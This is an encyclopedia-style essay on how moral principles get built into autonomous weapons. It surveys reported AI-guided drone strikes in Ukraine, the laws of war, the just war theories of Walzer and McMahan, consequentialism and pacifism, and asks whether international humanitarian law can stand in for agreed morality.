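# Moral uncertainty and the choice of ethical principles for autonomous weapons

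## What does it mean to give an autonomous weapon moral principles?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person with a rifle decides whom to shoot at the moment of shooting, but with an autonomous weapon someone has to make that decision earlier, before anyone knows who will be in front of it. The decision is partly moral, because it covers whom the weapon may kill and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable. Giving the weapon moral principles means making this decision, whether through written code, training data or mission orders, and does not require the machine to have a conscience. The decision is difficult because philosophers, soldiers and governments disagree about when killing in war is permissible, and a careful person may not be sure which view is right.

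### What counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars use similar definitions. The definition does not require AI, and it includes weapons that armies have had for decades, such as landmines, missile interceptors and the anti-radiation missiles that home in on enemy radar.

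A weapon can also be autonomous when people are involved. Writers on the subject often sort weapons by the human's place in a "loop", and *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, sets out the usual scheme. A weapon with a human in the loop works only if a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine does some of the work and a person can step in. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and engages targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The entry classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a given area as out of the loop, even though a commander can turn it off, because the gun does both the selecting and the engaging. The American definition of autonomous weapons likewise includes those that an operator supervises and can override.

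Some governments and scholars set a higher bar for calling a weapon autonomous. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this denial influenced the definition, which the ministry has since softened. They also criticize the definition proposed by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, in which an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states and perhaps its own rules of operation. They argue that this definition prejudges the legal debate, because no state could check in advance what such a weapon would do, and so no state could lawfully field it. This objection seems overstated, because Taddeo and Blanchard do not require that a weapon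 be able to change its rules, and a machine changes its internal state whenever it updates a variable.

Lundgren and Wood observe that the standard view is too broad if read literally. It covers war dogs, human soldiers, and a propaganda chatbot that picks out users online and posts messages at them. In 2026, a UN group of government experts agreed on a narrower wording for *lethal* autonomous weapons, which must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". That still covers an interceptor whose debris falls on a town. Lundgren and Wood settle on a base definition close to the American one, limited to machines and worded so that a broken weapon still counts. Regulators or engineers then add terms to suit their purpose. In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons"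 means.

Much of the disagreement about which weapons are autonomous eases if each function is considered separately. A weapon may navigate, search, recognise, choose, track or strike on its own while a person does the rest. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a trial in which drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven passed. The ministry stresses that a human still makes the decision to strike, so on the usual definition these drones are not autonomous weapons. They would be if the same software also chose the vehicle. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found this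 division of labour to be typical of Ukraine's systems. AI took over recognition, tracking or the final approach, but seldom the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it.

### Strikes that no human chose

By late 2026 there were two reports from Ukraine of weapons that had completed the whole chain and killed people. The evidence for one is much better than for the other.

New Scientist reported the earlier strike on 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises it as a test, about two years before the report, with drones "set to destroy anything in a given area". The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters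 flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator Mode", with no control link and no video feed, so nobody watched them select targets. Drones with human pilots went to look afterwards, and the count was "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially maintains that it fields no weapon able to select and engage targets without a human, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy's account is plausible given what the technology can do, but its only source is Kokhanovskyy himself, a Ukrainian drone maker.

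Physical evidence supports the other report. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an AI system had guided the drone that killed them, without any operator. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of the newspaper's investigation, describes the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in the drone that hit the city was unencrypted, so experts could view the terrain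 images it used to navigate and read the code, which showed what kinds of target its makers had trained it to attack. All of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the wreckage that the reporters photographed belonged to other drones in the series.

Whether that drone selected its own target depends on what counts as the target. Investigators think an operator set a course for the petrol station and that, on the approach, the software looked for something it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. If so, a person chose the station, but the machine chose the object to hit there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and adds that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The 2024 test, if it took place as described, is a clearer example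 of a machine choosing its target, but the evidence for it is weaker.

Apart from these two strikes, the record consists of trials and capabilities. A former defence minister has said that Ukraine is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths have been reported. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can also find and select targets, but this does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

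### Where the moral choice enters

Nobody has reported any ethical software in the Zaporizhzhia drone. People had still decided, indirectly, what it would attack and who might die nearby.

Developers set some of an autonomous weapon's moral principles when they design it. The software that recognises targets is usually a learned model, an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. A developer who trains the model to find propane tanks, but not to notice people beside them, has made a decision about those people. So has the engineer who picks the size of the warhead or sets the confidence score the model must reach before the drone dives.

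Then someone prepares the mission by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of object to attack. A drone ordered to hit anything it finds could be tolerable over an empty stretch of front line but monstrous over a market, even though it runs the same code. According to Kokhanovskyy, the setting in 2024 was as permissive as possible.

The last choice comes during the attack, when the sensors detect something nobody planned for. A person with a live link can call off the strike. Without a link, the weapon follows what the developers and mission planners entered beforehand, though they could not know what situation it would apply to. If they included no instruction for breaking off, whether by choice or neglect, the attack continues no matter who comes into view. A weapon with no explicit ethics in its code therefore still applies a standard for killing, and all three stages contribute to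 it. Explicit principles would at least let an outsider read the standard and object to it.

### The convoy and the laws of war

Suppose an armed drone finds an enemy convoy that is a lawful target. There is a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north, and a taxi with people in it to the south. The drone can hold fire, or it can attack and vary its weapon, aim point and timing, which affect who else dies because fragments and missed shots can hit bystanders. The case does not specify how many people are in the buildings, who is in the taxi or what the convoy will do if it gets through. The roboticist Ronald Arkin used this scenario to demonstrate his "ethical governor", a software component that checks proposed lethal actions against coded rules and blocks those that break them.

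The obvious source of principles is the laws of war (also called international humanitarian law), the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. Many of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state to conduct a weapons review, a legal check of any new weapon before use.

*Distinction* means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The convoy is a lawful target, but the apartment building, the taxi and the hospital are not. The hospital also has special protection, which it loses only if the enemy uses it for harmful acts and ignores a warning to stop. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. When it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires attackers to presume that the person is. The rule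 also applies to weapons, since Article 51 forbids attacks by any means "which cannot be directed at a specific military objective".

*Military necessity* permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires and that the other rules allow. If the crews have abandoned the convoy and the vehicles are burnt-out wrecks, another missile would serve no military purpose, so necessity does not permit it. A commander also cannot use necessity to excuse an attack on the hospital.

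The law permits some attacks that will kill civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A strike on the convoy that will probably kill the people in the taxi may therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on what destroying the convoy is expected to achieve. The judgement depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on what actually happened, and the treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive".

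The duty to take *precautions* is separate, and an attacker can break it even with a proportionate strike. Under Article 57, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If the taxi will have passed in two minutes and the convoy will still be in range, the attacker should wait.

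Finally, attackers must spare soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered, been captured or been wounded too badly to defend themselves, provided that they attempt no hostile act and do not try to escape. A soldier can gain this protection in seconds. If the first missile stops the convoy and a driver climbs out with his hands up, he is no longer a lawful target. A drone that fits Kokhanovskyy's description, "Everything it sees will be killed", would kill him anyway.

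Armed forces add their own *rules of engagement*, which set when and how troops may use force in a given mission. These rules may be stricter than the law but never more permissive. For instance, a commander might require headquarters to approve any strike within 500 metres of a hospital, and drop the requirement for a battle in open desert. Standing national policies can work in the same way. No treaty bans autonomous weapons in general, but Ukraine has set a limit for itself. Small Wars Journal describes it as a prohibition on AI in the final stage of interception, while Tom's Hardware describes it as a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. The second description fits better with the ministry's own trials, in which AI steers the final stage after a person has decided on the strike.

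### Not knowing and not agreeing

The operator of the drone above the convoy may be unsure whether the people in the taxi are a driver and a passenger on the way home or two officers who have left the column. This is *factual uncertainty*, not knowing what is the case, and a better camera or another minute of watching might remove it. When a recognition model gives a probability of 0.9 that a vehicle is military, the figure measures only factual uncertainty.

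Now suppose a conscientious designer knows that the taxi carries two civilians, that the strike will kill them, and that the convoy is bringing up shells that gunners will fire into a town tonight. The designer might still not know whether it is right to kill the two civilians to stop the shells. This is *moral uncertainty*, which means not knowing what is right even when the facts are known, so better sensors can't reduce it. The designer may lean one way, perhaps strongly, and still accept that the opposite view could be correct.

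*Moral disagreement* can exist without any doubt. Imagine that two allied armies share the drone. One army's staff are certain that the attacker must let the convoy go rather than kill the people in the taxi, and the other's are equally certain that the town comes first. Each could write its rule into the software, but the shared drone can follow only one of them. A method that helps one undecided person to act will not tell the armies whose rule to use. Disagreement can lead to uncertainty, because learning that honest and well-informed colleagues hold the opposite view is some reason to be less sure of one's own. In politics, though, disagreement often does not make people less sure. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the 128 states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate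 even to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

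## Where do moral theories of war disagree about what a weapon should do?

Each of the two armies that share the drone over the convoy could find a philosopher to defend its rule. Most writing on killing in war belongs to one of four schools: traditional just war theory, a revisionist version of it, consequentialism and pacifism. The first three disagree more about why killing is permissible than about whom an attacker may kill. Only disagreement about whom an attacker may kill matters for a weapon, so we should ask whether each dispute would visibly change the weapon's behaviour.

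### Equal soldiers and immune civilians

The modern debate starts from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), by the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, summarizes Walzer's position in three principles. Soldiers may target only other soldiers. Any unintended harm they do to civilians must be proportionate to the military gain. Soldiers who follow both rules fight permissibly, whatever their side is fighting for.

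The last principle means that a soldier in an invading army does nothing wrong by shooting a defender, even though the invasion is a crime. Walzer argues that few soldiers choose their wars, that they face opponents in the same position, "poor sods, just like me", and that the blame for the war lies with the leaders on whichever side started it. In his view, soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other. In exchange, they lose their own immunity from attack, because each has allowed himself to become a dangerous man. Civilians on both sides have not done this, so they keep their immunity.

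Attacks on soldiers still kill civilians. Walzer starts from *double effect*, a medieval Catholic principle, to explain when this is permissible. The principle allows an act with a foreseeable bad effect if (1) the act is legitimate in itself, (2) its direct effect is acceptable, (3) the person aims only at that effect and does not use the bad one as a means, and (4) the good is large enough to compensate for the bad. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry* (Leveringhaus, 2022) illustrates the third condition with two bombers. Tim bombs civilians to scare the enemy into surrender, while Tom bombs a munitions factory and kills people nearby. Only Tim uses the deaths as a means, since Tom's raid would have worked just as well with nobody there.

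Walzer thinks double effect excuses attackers too easily, since someone can foresee many deaths without intending any of them. His example is Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War who had to clear cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. The safe method was to throw first and look afterwards. Richards shouted a warning first, although any Germans inside might have come out firing. At one cellar he had shouted twice and was about to pull the pin when a young woman answered. Double effect would have let him throw without warning, but Walzer's stricter version, *double intention*, would not have, because it also requires the attacker to try to reduce the foreseeable harm, "accepting costs to himself".

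A designer can meet most of the requirements of double effect by keeping civilians off the target list and adding a proportionality check. Double intention also requires actions such as giving a warning, making a second pass or waiting for a clearer view, all of which an engineer can specify.

### Who is liable?

Revisionists reject the moral equality of soldiers. If someone attacks you unjustly and you fight back, you keep your right to life, and your attacker gains no right to kill you in self-defence. Jeff McMahan, in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006), sees no reason for this to change in war. On this view, soldiers who resist an invasion have done nothing to lose their rights, so the invaders kill innocent people even when they hit only military targets.

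McMahan considers several arguments for treating war as an exception. One is that soldiers consent to the danger, as boxers do, but people whose country has just been invaded have not consented. Another is that soldiers fight under duress. McMahan replies that a threat to your life may excuse you for killing a third person but cannot give you a right to do it. Gladiators may have been a special case, since both men would have died if they had refused to fight, but soldiers are almost never in that position. A more promising argument is that armed forces can protect people only if their members obey reliably, so a soldier may have a moral reason to serve even in a war that turns out to be unjust.

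Proportionality is also a problem for the unjust side. McMahan points out in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004) that nobody can weigh civilian deaths against a contribution to victory without valuing the victory. A Nazi soldier who judged honestly would have found nothing of value in his side's victory to weigh against the deaths.

McMahan replaces the distinction between soldiers and civilians with *liability*. A person is liable to attack if he has lost the right not to be attacked, so that the attack does not wrong him. *Duty and Liability* (2012) lists the conditions for killing from McMahan's *Killing in War*: the person is responsible for creating a threat of wrongful harm to someone, and killing him is necessary to avert that threat and proportionate to it.

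McMahan's view depends mainly on who is responsible for a threat, and he defends it with a science fiction case. A villain has put a device in a woman's brain that forces her to hunt you down. The villain is now on a respirator and cannot call her off. You can shoot her or escape in a car by taking the battery that powers the respirator. McMahan thinks you should take the battery, because the villain is responsible for the threat even though he no longer poses one. *Duty and Liability* objects that the responsibility condition is too restrictive.

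Other critics worry that McMahan's view makes too many people liable. Voters and taxpayers bear some responsibility for an unjust war, and a frightened conscript may not bear much more. Seth Lazar calls this the responsibility dilemma. If little responsibility is enough to make someone liable, civilians are exposed to attack, but if much more is required, so many soldiers are protected that hardly anyone could fight a war permissibly. McMahan answers that liability comes in degrees. A voter's share is so small that killing the voter would be wildly disproportionate, and since attackers can rarely tell which civilians are responsible, they should presume that none are. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves his practical advice about civilians close to Walzer's.

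### Counting the consequences, or refusing to kill

For a consequentialist, the right act is the one with the best results. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick applied this to war in a rule that both Walzer and McMahan discuss: a soldier should do no harm that is large compared with what it contributes to defeating the enemy. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, describe Ronald Arkin's case for autonomous weapons as consequentialist because it justifies deploying them as long as fewer people die than if humans did the fighting. Simpson and Müller agree that some of these weapons are permissible, but they do not accept that the total number of deaths settles the matter.

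A weapon that worked out the consequences of each strike separately would be dangerous, because its owners would decide how much their own victory was worth, and armies tend to overrate that. Many consequentialists therefore defend general rules. Richard Brandt, in *Utilitarianism and the Rules of War* (1972), asked what rules impartial people would choose if they did not know which side of a war they would be on. He argued that they would choose rules that do the most good in the long run, and would allow heavy civilian losses only where these significantly improved the chance of winning.

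In *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), George Mavrodes gave an argument that consequentialists can use. He argued that innocence does not explain why civilians are immune from attack, since an enthusiastic civilian may be guiltier than a reluctant conscript. If nations could settle their wars by single combat between champions, far fewer people would die, and everyone would have a strong reason to keep to the arrangement. Mavrodes saw civilian immunity as a less ambitious arrangement of the same sort. In his view, the duty to respect it depends on the convention being in force, like the duty to drive on the correct side of the road.

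This disagreement could affect a weapon's software. If the enemy began to bomb cities, the convention might collapse, which could justify relaxing the rule in a weapon built on Mavrodes's argument. The rule would still hold in a weapon built on Walzer's argument, because civilians do not forfeit their rights when their government misbehaves.

Absolute pacifists reject all killing, while other pacifists object specifically to war. Robert Holmes, in *On War and Morality* (1989), argued that modern war inevitably kills innocent people and that the usual justifications do not excuse this. Better targeting rules would satisfy neither group. An interceptor that shoots down unmanned missiles over open ground would come closest to an autonomous weapon that pacifists could accept, but even that helps a state to go on fighting.

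### Four test cases

The table shows what each view implies in four cases. For consequentialism, it gives the verdict from judging the act directly and, where this differs, the verdict from following a general rule.

| Case | Just war theory | Revisionism | Consequentialism | Pacifism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon serves the unjust side | It may attack enemy soldiers, under the same rules as the other side | It must hold fire, except to stop wrongdoing by the just side | It should not help a bad cause to win; a general rule would set the same limits for both sides | Hold fire |
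| A sleeping or retreating soldier whom it could spare | It may kill him; sparing him is a kindness | It may kill him if he serves the unjust side and his death is necessary and proportionate | It should kill him only if this prevents more harm than it does | Spare him |
| A civilian who works in a munitions factory | It may attack her at work if there is no other good way to stop production, but never at home | It may attack her only if she is responsible enough for an unjust threat | Her death is a cost to set against the weapons she would have made; a general rule may protect her | Spare her |
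| Risk to accept in order to spare civilians | A good deal, up to the point where the mission would fail or be too costly to repeat | More for civilians than for soldiers, and more for conscripts than for willing fighters | Whatever keeps the total harm lowest, counting all lives | No attack, so no risk to share out |

The theories differ most about a weapon on the unjust side, but that is also where the difference would be hardest to see in the weapon's behavior. A government could install McMahan's principle and nothing would change, because it would also set the weapon to treat its cause as just. McMahan accepts that urging restraint on both sides can be useful, though he regards such rules as a way to limit violence and not as genuine moral requirements. What the laws of war should do about this is a separate question.

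Autonomy weakens Walzer's argument that soldiers have an equal right to kill. He bases that right on their being victims of a war they did not make. A drone is not a victim, so any permission for it to kill would have to come from the people who send it. An operator may have as little choice as a conscript, but Walzer says explicitly that those who make an unjust war have no such right. His argument therefore gives less support to the use of an autonomous weapon that a government launches with few soldiers involved than to killing by an army of conscripts.

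A weapon's treatment of a sleeping soldier could depend on which theory it follows. Walzer collects five accounts by soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not shoot a half-dressed man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Robert Graves disliked the idea of shooting a German who was bathing and handed the rifle to a sergeant, who killed the man. Walzer thinks shooting would have been permissible in every case, because soldiers as a class may be attacked at any time unless they are wounded or captured. A weapon that attacked whenever his theory permits it would kill all five men. Its designers would have to add a further restriction if they wanted it to hold fire as some of these soldiers did.

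McMahan agrees that a sleeping soldier on the unjust side is a legitimate target, since he is taking part in an attack that has many phases. But he would treat some soldiers more gently than others. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Republican Guard was a well-paid volunteer force, while many of the troops in the desert were conscripts serving under threats to themselves and their families. McMahan suggests that the coalition may have had to accept greater risks to limit the harm to the conscripts. If a weapon could tell the two groups apart, McMahan's theory, unlike Walzer's, would require it to treat them differently. A consequentialist would want to know what the soldier will do next, because killing a man who is going home for good achieves very little.

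Walzer distinguishes what soldiers need to fight from what they need to live, so he allows attacks on workers in a tank factory but not on workers in a food plant, even one that packs only army rations. For McMahan, liability to attack depends on justice and responsibility. A worker who makes shells to repel an invasion is not liable, while one who makes them for the invader may be. People who never go near a weapon may also be liable. In 1954, executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the US government to organise a coup in Guatemala, and McMahan argues that they were legitimate targets if attacking them would have stopped the coup as effectively as attacking soldiers.

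In practice, the three views that permit war would often lead to the same strike. The weapon would hit the factory when the fewest people were inside and leave the workers' homes alone. The views differ more when the weapon hunts named individuals. McMahan's principle could allow it to target a company director, though only with better evidence than an attacker usually has, while Walzer's would forbid it.

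### Whose risk?

Double intention does not specify how much risk an attacker must accept. Walzer gives no figure, because the answer varies with the target, the urgency and the available technology, but he gives examples. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew very low, at greater risk to themselves, so that they would kill fewer of their compatriots. In 1943 the Allies sent commandos instead of bombers against the heavy water plant at Vemork in Norway, partly to spare civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. American aircraft later bombed the plant and killed 22 civilians. Walzer sets the limit at roughly the point where more risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

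In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin rejected this for the fight against terrorism. They ranked a state's duties and put the lives of its own soldiers above those of foreign civilians in territory the state does not effectively control. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a good reason to endanger him. They also held that when terrorists operate among civilians in such territory, the terrorists are responsible for the danger. Kasher and Yadlin still wanted the army to warn civilians and limit the harm to them, but not by sacrificing its soldiers' lives.

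Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* (2009) that soldiers should bear more of the risk because they carry weapons and endanger the civilians around them. They imagined that Hezbollah had seized an Israeli kibbutz, and varied who was inside: Israelis, visitors from abroad, or villagers from southern Lebanon. They argued that the army should take the same care in every version. This seems right if immunity comes from being a civilian and not from citizenship. Kasher and Yadlin can answer that states have special duties to their own people. Walzer had accepted this in 1977, but insisted that a soldier's basic obligations to civilians do not depend on nationality.

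Much of this disagreement disappears when the attacker is a machine. Kasher and Yadlin rank a soldier's life above a foreign civilian's, but their argument gives no reason to rank a drone above a civilian. On either view, the drone above the convoy should fly lower, circle again and wait for the taxi to pass, even if the enemy is likely to shoot it down. With an unmanned aircraft, no pilot has to give up safety for precision, as the Free French pilots did.

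The dispute can come back indirectly. If the drone's precautions let the enemy shoot it down and the convoy gets through, soldiers may die the next day as a result. An army with few drones may also reach Walzer's limit because it could not repeat the operation. Otherwise, the "costs" that double intention requires an attacker to accept become money, time and missed targets. For a drone like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, paying for a sensor that detects people near a propane tank is the equivalent of Richards shouting into the cellar.

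Autonomous weapons may also protect soldiers by shifting risk onto civilians. Simpson and Müller regard fairness in redistributing risk as the crucial moral question about these weapons. They borrow from engineering the idea of a *tolerance level*, the reliability that a system must reach given its cost, its value and who suffers when it fails. They argue that a weapon need not be free of error, just as a bridge need not survive every conceivable flood, and conclude that some autonomous weapons will meet the standard of fairness. But if an army replaces careful soldiers with a machine that mistakes more civilians for fighters, the army benefits while civilians face more danger. That is a good reason to hold the machine to a higher standard than the soldiers it replaces.

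### How divided are philosophers?

No large survey has asked philosophers about these four cases, but there are figures on the broader theories behind them. The latest survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, dates from 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,741 philosophers to its question on normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong:

| View | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
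|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics (act as a person of good character would) | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology (some duties and rights hold whatever the consequences) | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism (bring about the best results) | 30.6% | 21.4% |

The figures in the first column overlap because respondents could choose more than one view. No theory has a majority, even counting respondents who only lean towards it.

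This is indirect evidence about war, because most of the respondents do not specialise in the ethics of killing, and because Walzer and McMahan both rely on individual rights, so a count of deontologists does not favour either view. Philosophers agree more about some cases than about theories. In the same survey, 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13% would not. When asked about pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, 56% opposed it and 22% supported it. The majority answers fit double effect, since the one person's death is a side effect in the first case and the means in the second, though other principles could also explain them.

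The disagreement is still a reason for a designer to be uncertain. At most one of several contradictory theories can be wholly right, so many intelligent people who have studied the question for years must be wrong. A designer who favours one theory needs some reason to think that its opponents are the ones who are mistaken. Finding the arguments for it convincing is a weak reason, because its opponents find their own arguments convincing too. A further problem is how much weight to give each theory and how a machine could act on those weights.

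Disagreement between moral theories does not show that there is no correct answer. In the late nineteenth century, physicists and geologists disagreed by hundreds of millions of years about the age of the Earth, although it had a definite age. Radioactive dating eventually settled that dispute, and nothing similar is in sight for ethics. This makes a correct answer harder to find, but it does not rule one out. In the PhilPapers survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, while 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

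## Can the laws of war stand in for an agreed morality?

A government that builds autonomous weapons cannot wait for philosophers to agree on a moral theory, but it has already promised to obey the laws of war. The simplest proposal is therefore to program the weapons to follow those laws, without relying on a moral theory.

### What states have agreed

Wikipedia's *List of parties to the Geneva Conventions* counts 196 states that have ratified the four conventions of 1949, including every member of the United Nations. No moral theory has comparable support. The law is also easier to consult. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, observes in *Army of None* (2018), a talk about his book of the same name, that the laws of war "are written down". People who disagree about what these laws mean can at least refer to the same text, whereas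 ethics offers many competing theories.

People can also accept the same rule for different reasons. Walzer supports the rule against attacking civilians because they have done nothing to lose their immunity, and Mavrodes supports it because a shared convention saves lives. McMahan, in *Laws of War*, thinks that a few civilians are morally liable to attack, but he wants an absolute legal rule because soldiers would abuse any exceptions. Even a pacifist can prefer a war with the rule to a war without it. All four could therefore agree that a drone's software must never let it aim at a civilian, even though they disagree about why.

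The law does not settle whether to use autonomous weapons at all. Scharre points out that it regulates the effects of an attack but does not require a human to choose the target. A weapon can therefore be lawful in one place and not in another. A large metal object deep under water is a military submarine rather than a school or hospital, so an undersea weapon could lawfully attack it today, though it might sink a friendly submarine. It would be much harder to use a similar weapon lawfully in a crowded city. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly concludes that distinction limits where, when and under what restrictions an army may use these weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban.

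### The girl with the goats

Scharre also tells the best-known story against relying on the law. He was in a Ranger sniper team on a mountaintop in Afghanistan, watching for Taliban fighters crossing from Pakistan, and people in a nearby village knew the soldiers were there. A girl of five or six came out with some goats and walked in a long loop around the team, reporting its position by radio. Taliban fighters arrived after she left, and the gunfight brought out the whole village, so the team had to leave. When the soldiers later discussed what to do if another civilian found them, they thought they might search the person for a radio, but nobody mentioned shooting the girl.

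Scharre believes shooting the girl would have been legal, because she was scouting for the enemy and the laws of war set no minimum age for a target. But he also believes it would have been wrong, because someone had pressed her into the job and she knew no better. He says a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl".

This conclusion is too quick, partly because it depends on what the soldiers knew. In Scharre's talk, the team seems to have realised only later that she had a radio, but Burt (2018), in *Book review*, dates the incident to 2004 and writes that they realised it while she was circling. If they did not yet know, the law protected her, since attackers must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Once they knew, she was a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, and Scharre is probably right that the law allowed them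 to shoot her for as long as she kept reporting.

But the law would not have required the machine to kill the girl. A machine that obeys the law would kill her only if someone had also told it to attack every lawful target. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, says more carefully that a weapon "might legally target" her, and concludes that an ethical weapon would have to know right from wrong. Saving her would have taken much less, because a rule against firing at anyone who looks like a child would have been enough. But someone must think of each such rule before the weapon meets a case that needs it.

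The story still shows that law and morality can differ. Scharre's reason for sparing the girl is that she was not responsible for what she was doing. This reason matters greatly in McMahan's theory of liability but has no bearing on who may legally be attacked.

### A law for people who make mistakes

McMahan thinks that law and morality must differ for now, because people make laws to serve a purpose and the best rule for that purpose may permit wrongs. The law permits an invading soldier to kill a defender, which he thinks morality forbids. It also protects every civilian who stays out of the fighting, although he thinks justice could occasionally favour killing one who was heavily responsible for an unjust war.

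He would keep such a law because most soldiers believe their own side is in the right, and no recognised authority corrects them. If the law allowed something only to the just side, both sides would do it. People with no right to an exception for guilty civilians would be the most likely to use it. Punishing every invader who killed a defender would also backfire. Parry and Viehoff's *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges* describes this line of argument, in which soldiers would ignore a ban on killing defenders and have no incentive to spare civilians or to surrender.

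The law therefore deliberately permits killings that McMahan thinks may be close to murder. He replies that permitting a wrong is very different from committing one. Lawmakers who permit these killings kill nobody themselves, and they create conditions in which people violate fewer rights. He admits that more needs to be said, and he hopes that new international institutions will eventually allow the law to follow morality more closely.

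McMahan's argument explains why it is good to have such a law, but a soldier could accept it and still ask why he should obey when the law is wrong about the case in front of him. The legal philosopher Adil Haque offers an answer in an article and a later book, both titled *Law and Morality at War*. In the article, Haque (2012) argues that the purpose of the laws of war is to help soldiers do what morality already requires. The book (2017) draws on Joseph Raz's theory of authority, in which a rule binds you if following it would make you act better, by the standards that already apply to you, than relying on your own judgement would.

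Parry and Viehoff describe how Haque applies this to war. Soldiers are bad at judging who is liable to attack, and fear, hatred and bias make them worse. A soldier on the just side will therefore commit fewer wrongs if he aims only at combatants than if he decides case by case. A soldier on the unjust side does wrong whomever he kills, but he does less wrong by killing soldiers than by killing civilians, partly because civilians are less able to defend themselves. So both soldiers have a moral reason to follow the same law.

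Parry and Viehoff object that Haque compares the law only with a soldier's unaided judgement. If the soldier could follow a third policy that worked better than either, the law would not bind him. They also argue that following an authority of this kind does not clear a person of blame. For example, a lifeguard has skipped the training session on where a hidden sandbank lies. Three swimmers are drowning, and a man on the beach directs her along the sandbank to two of them, while the third drowns. She is right to follow his directions, but she still wrongs the third swimmer, because with the training she could have saved all three. Similarly, a soldier who obeys the laws of war because he cannot judge his own cause may still wrong the people he kills.

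The objection is stronger when it concerns designers. Waldron (2018), in *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*, urges caution about revising the law because people have to apply it amid "fear, confusion, and violence". A drone feels no fear or hatred, and its designers can spend months working on a rule with lawyers. They could adopt a better policy than the law alone, such as sparing children with radios. But they are probably no better than soldiers at judging their own country's cause, and a camera cannot show how responsible someone is for a war. Haque's argument therefore still gives designers good reason to respect every legal prohibition, but less reason to do everything the law permits.

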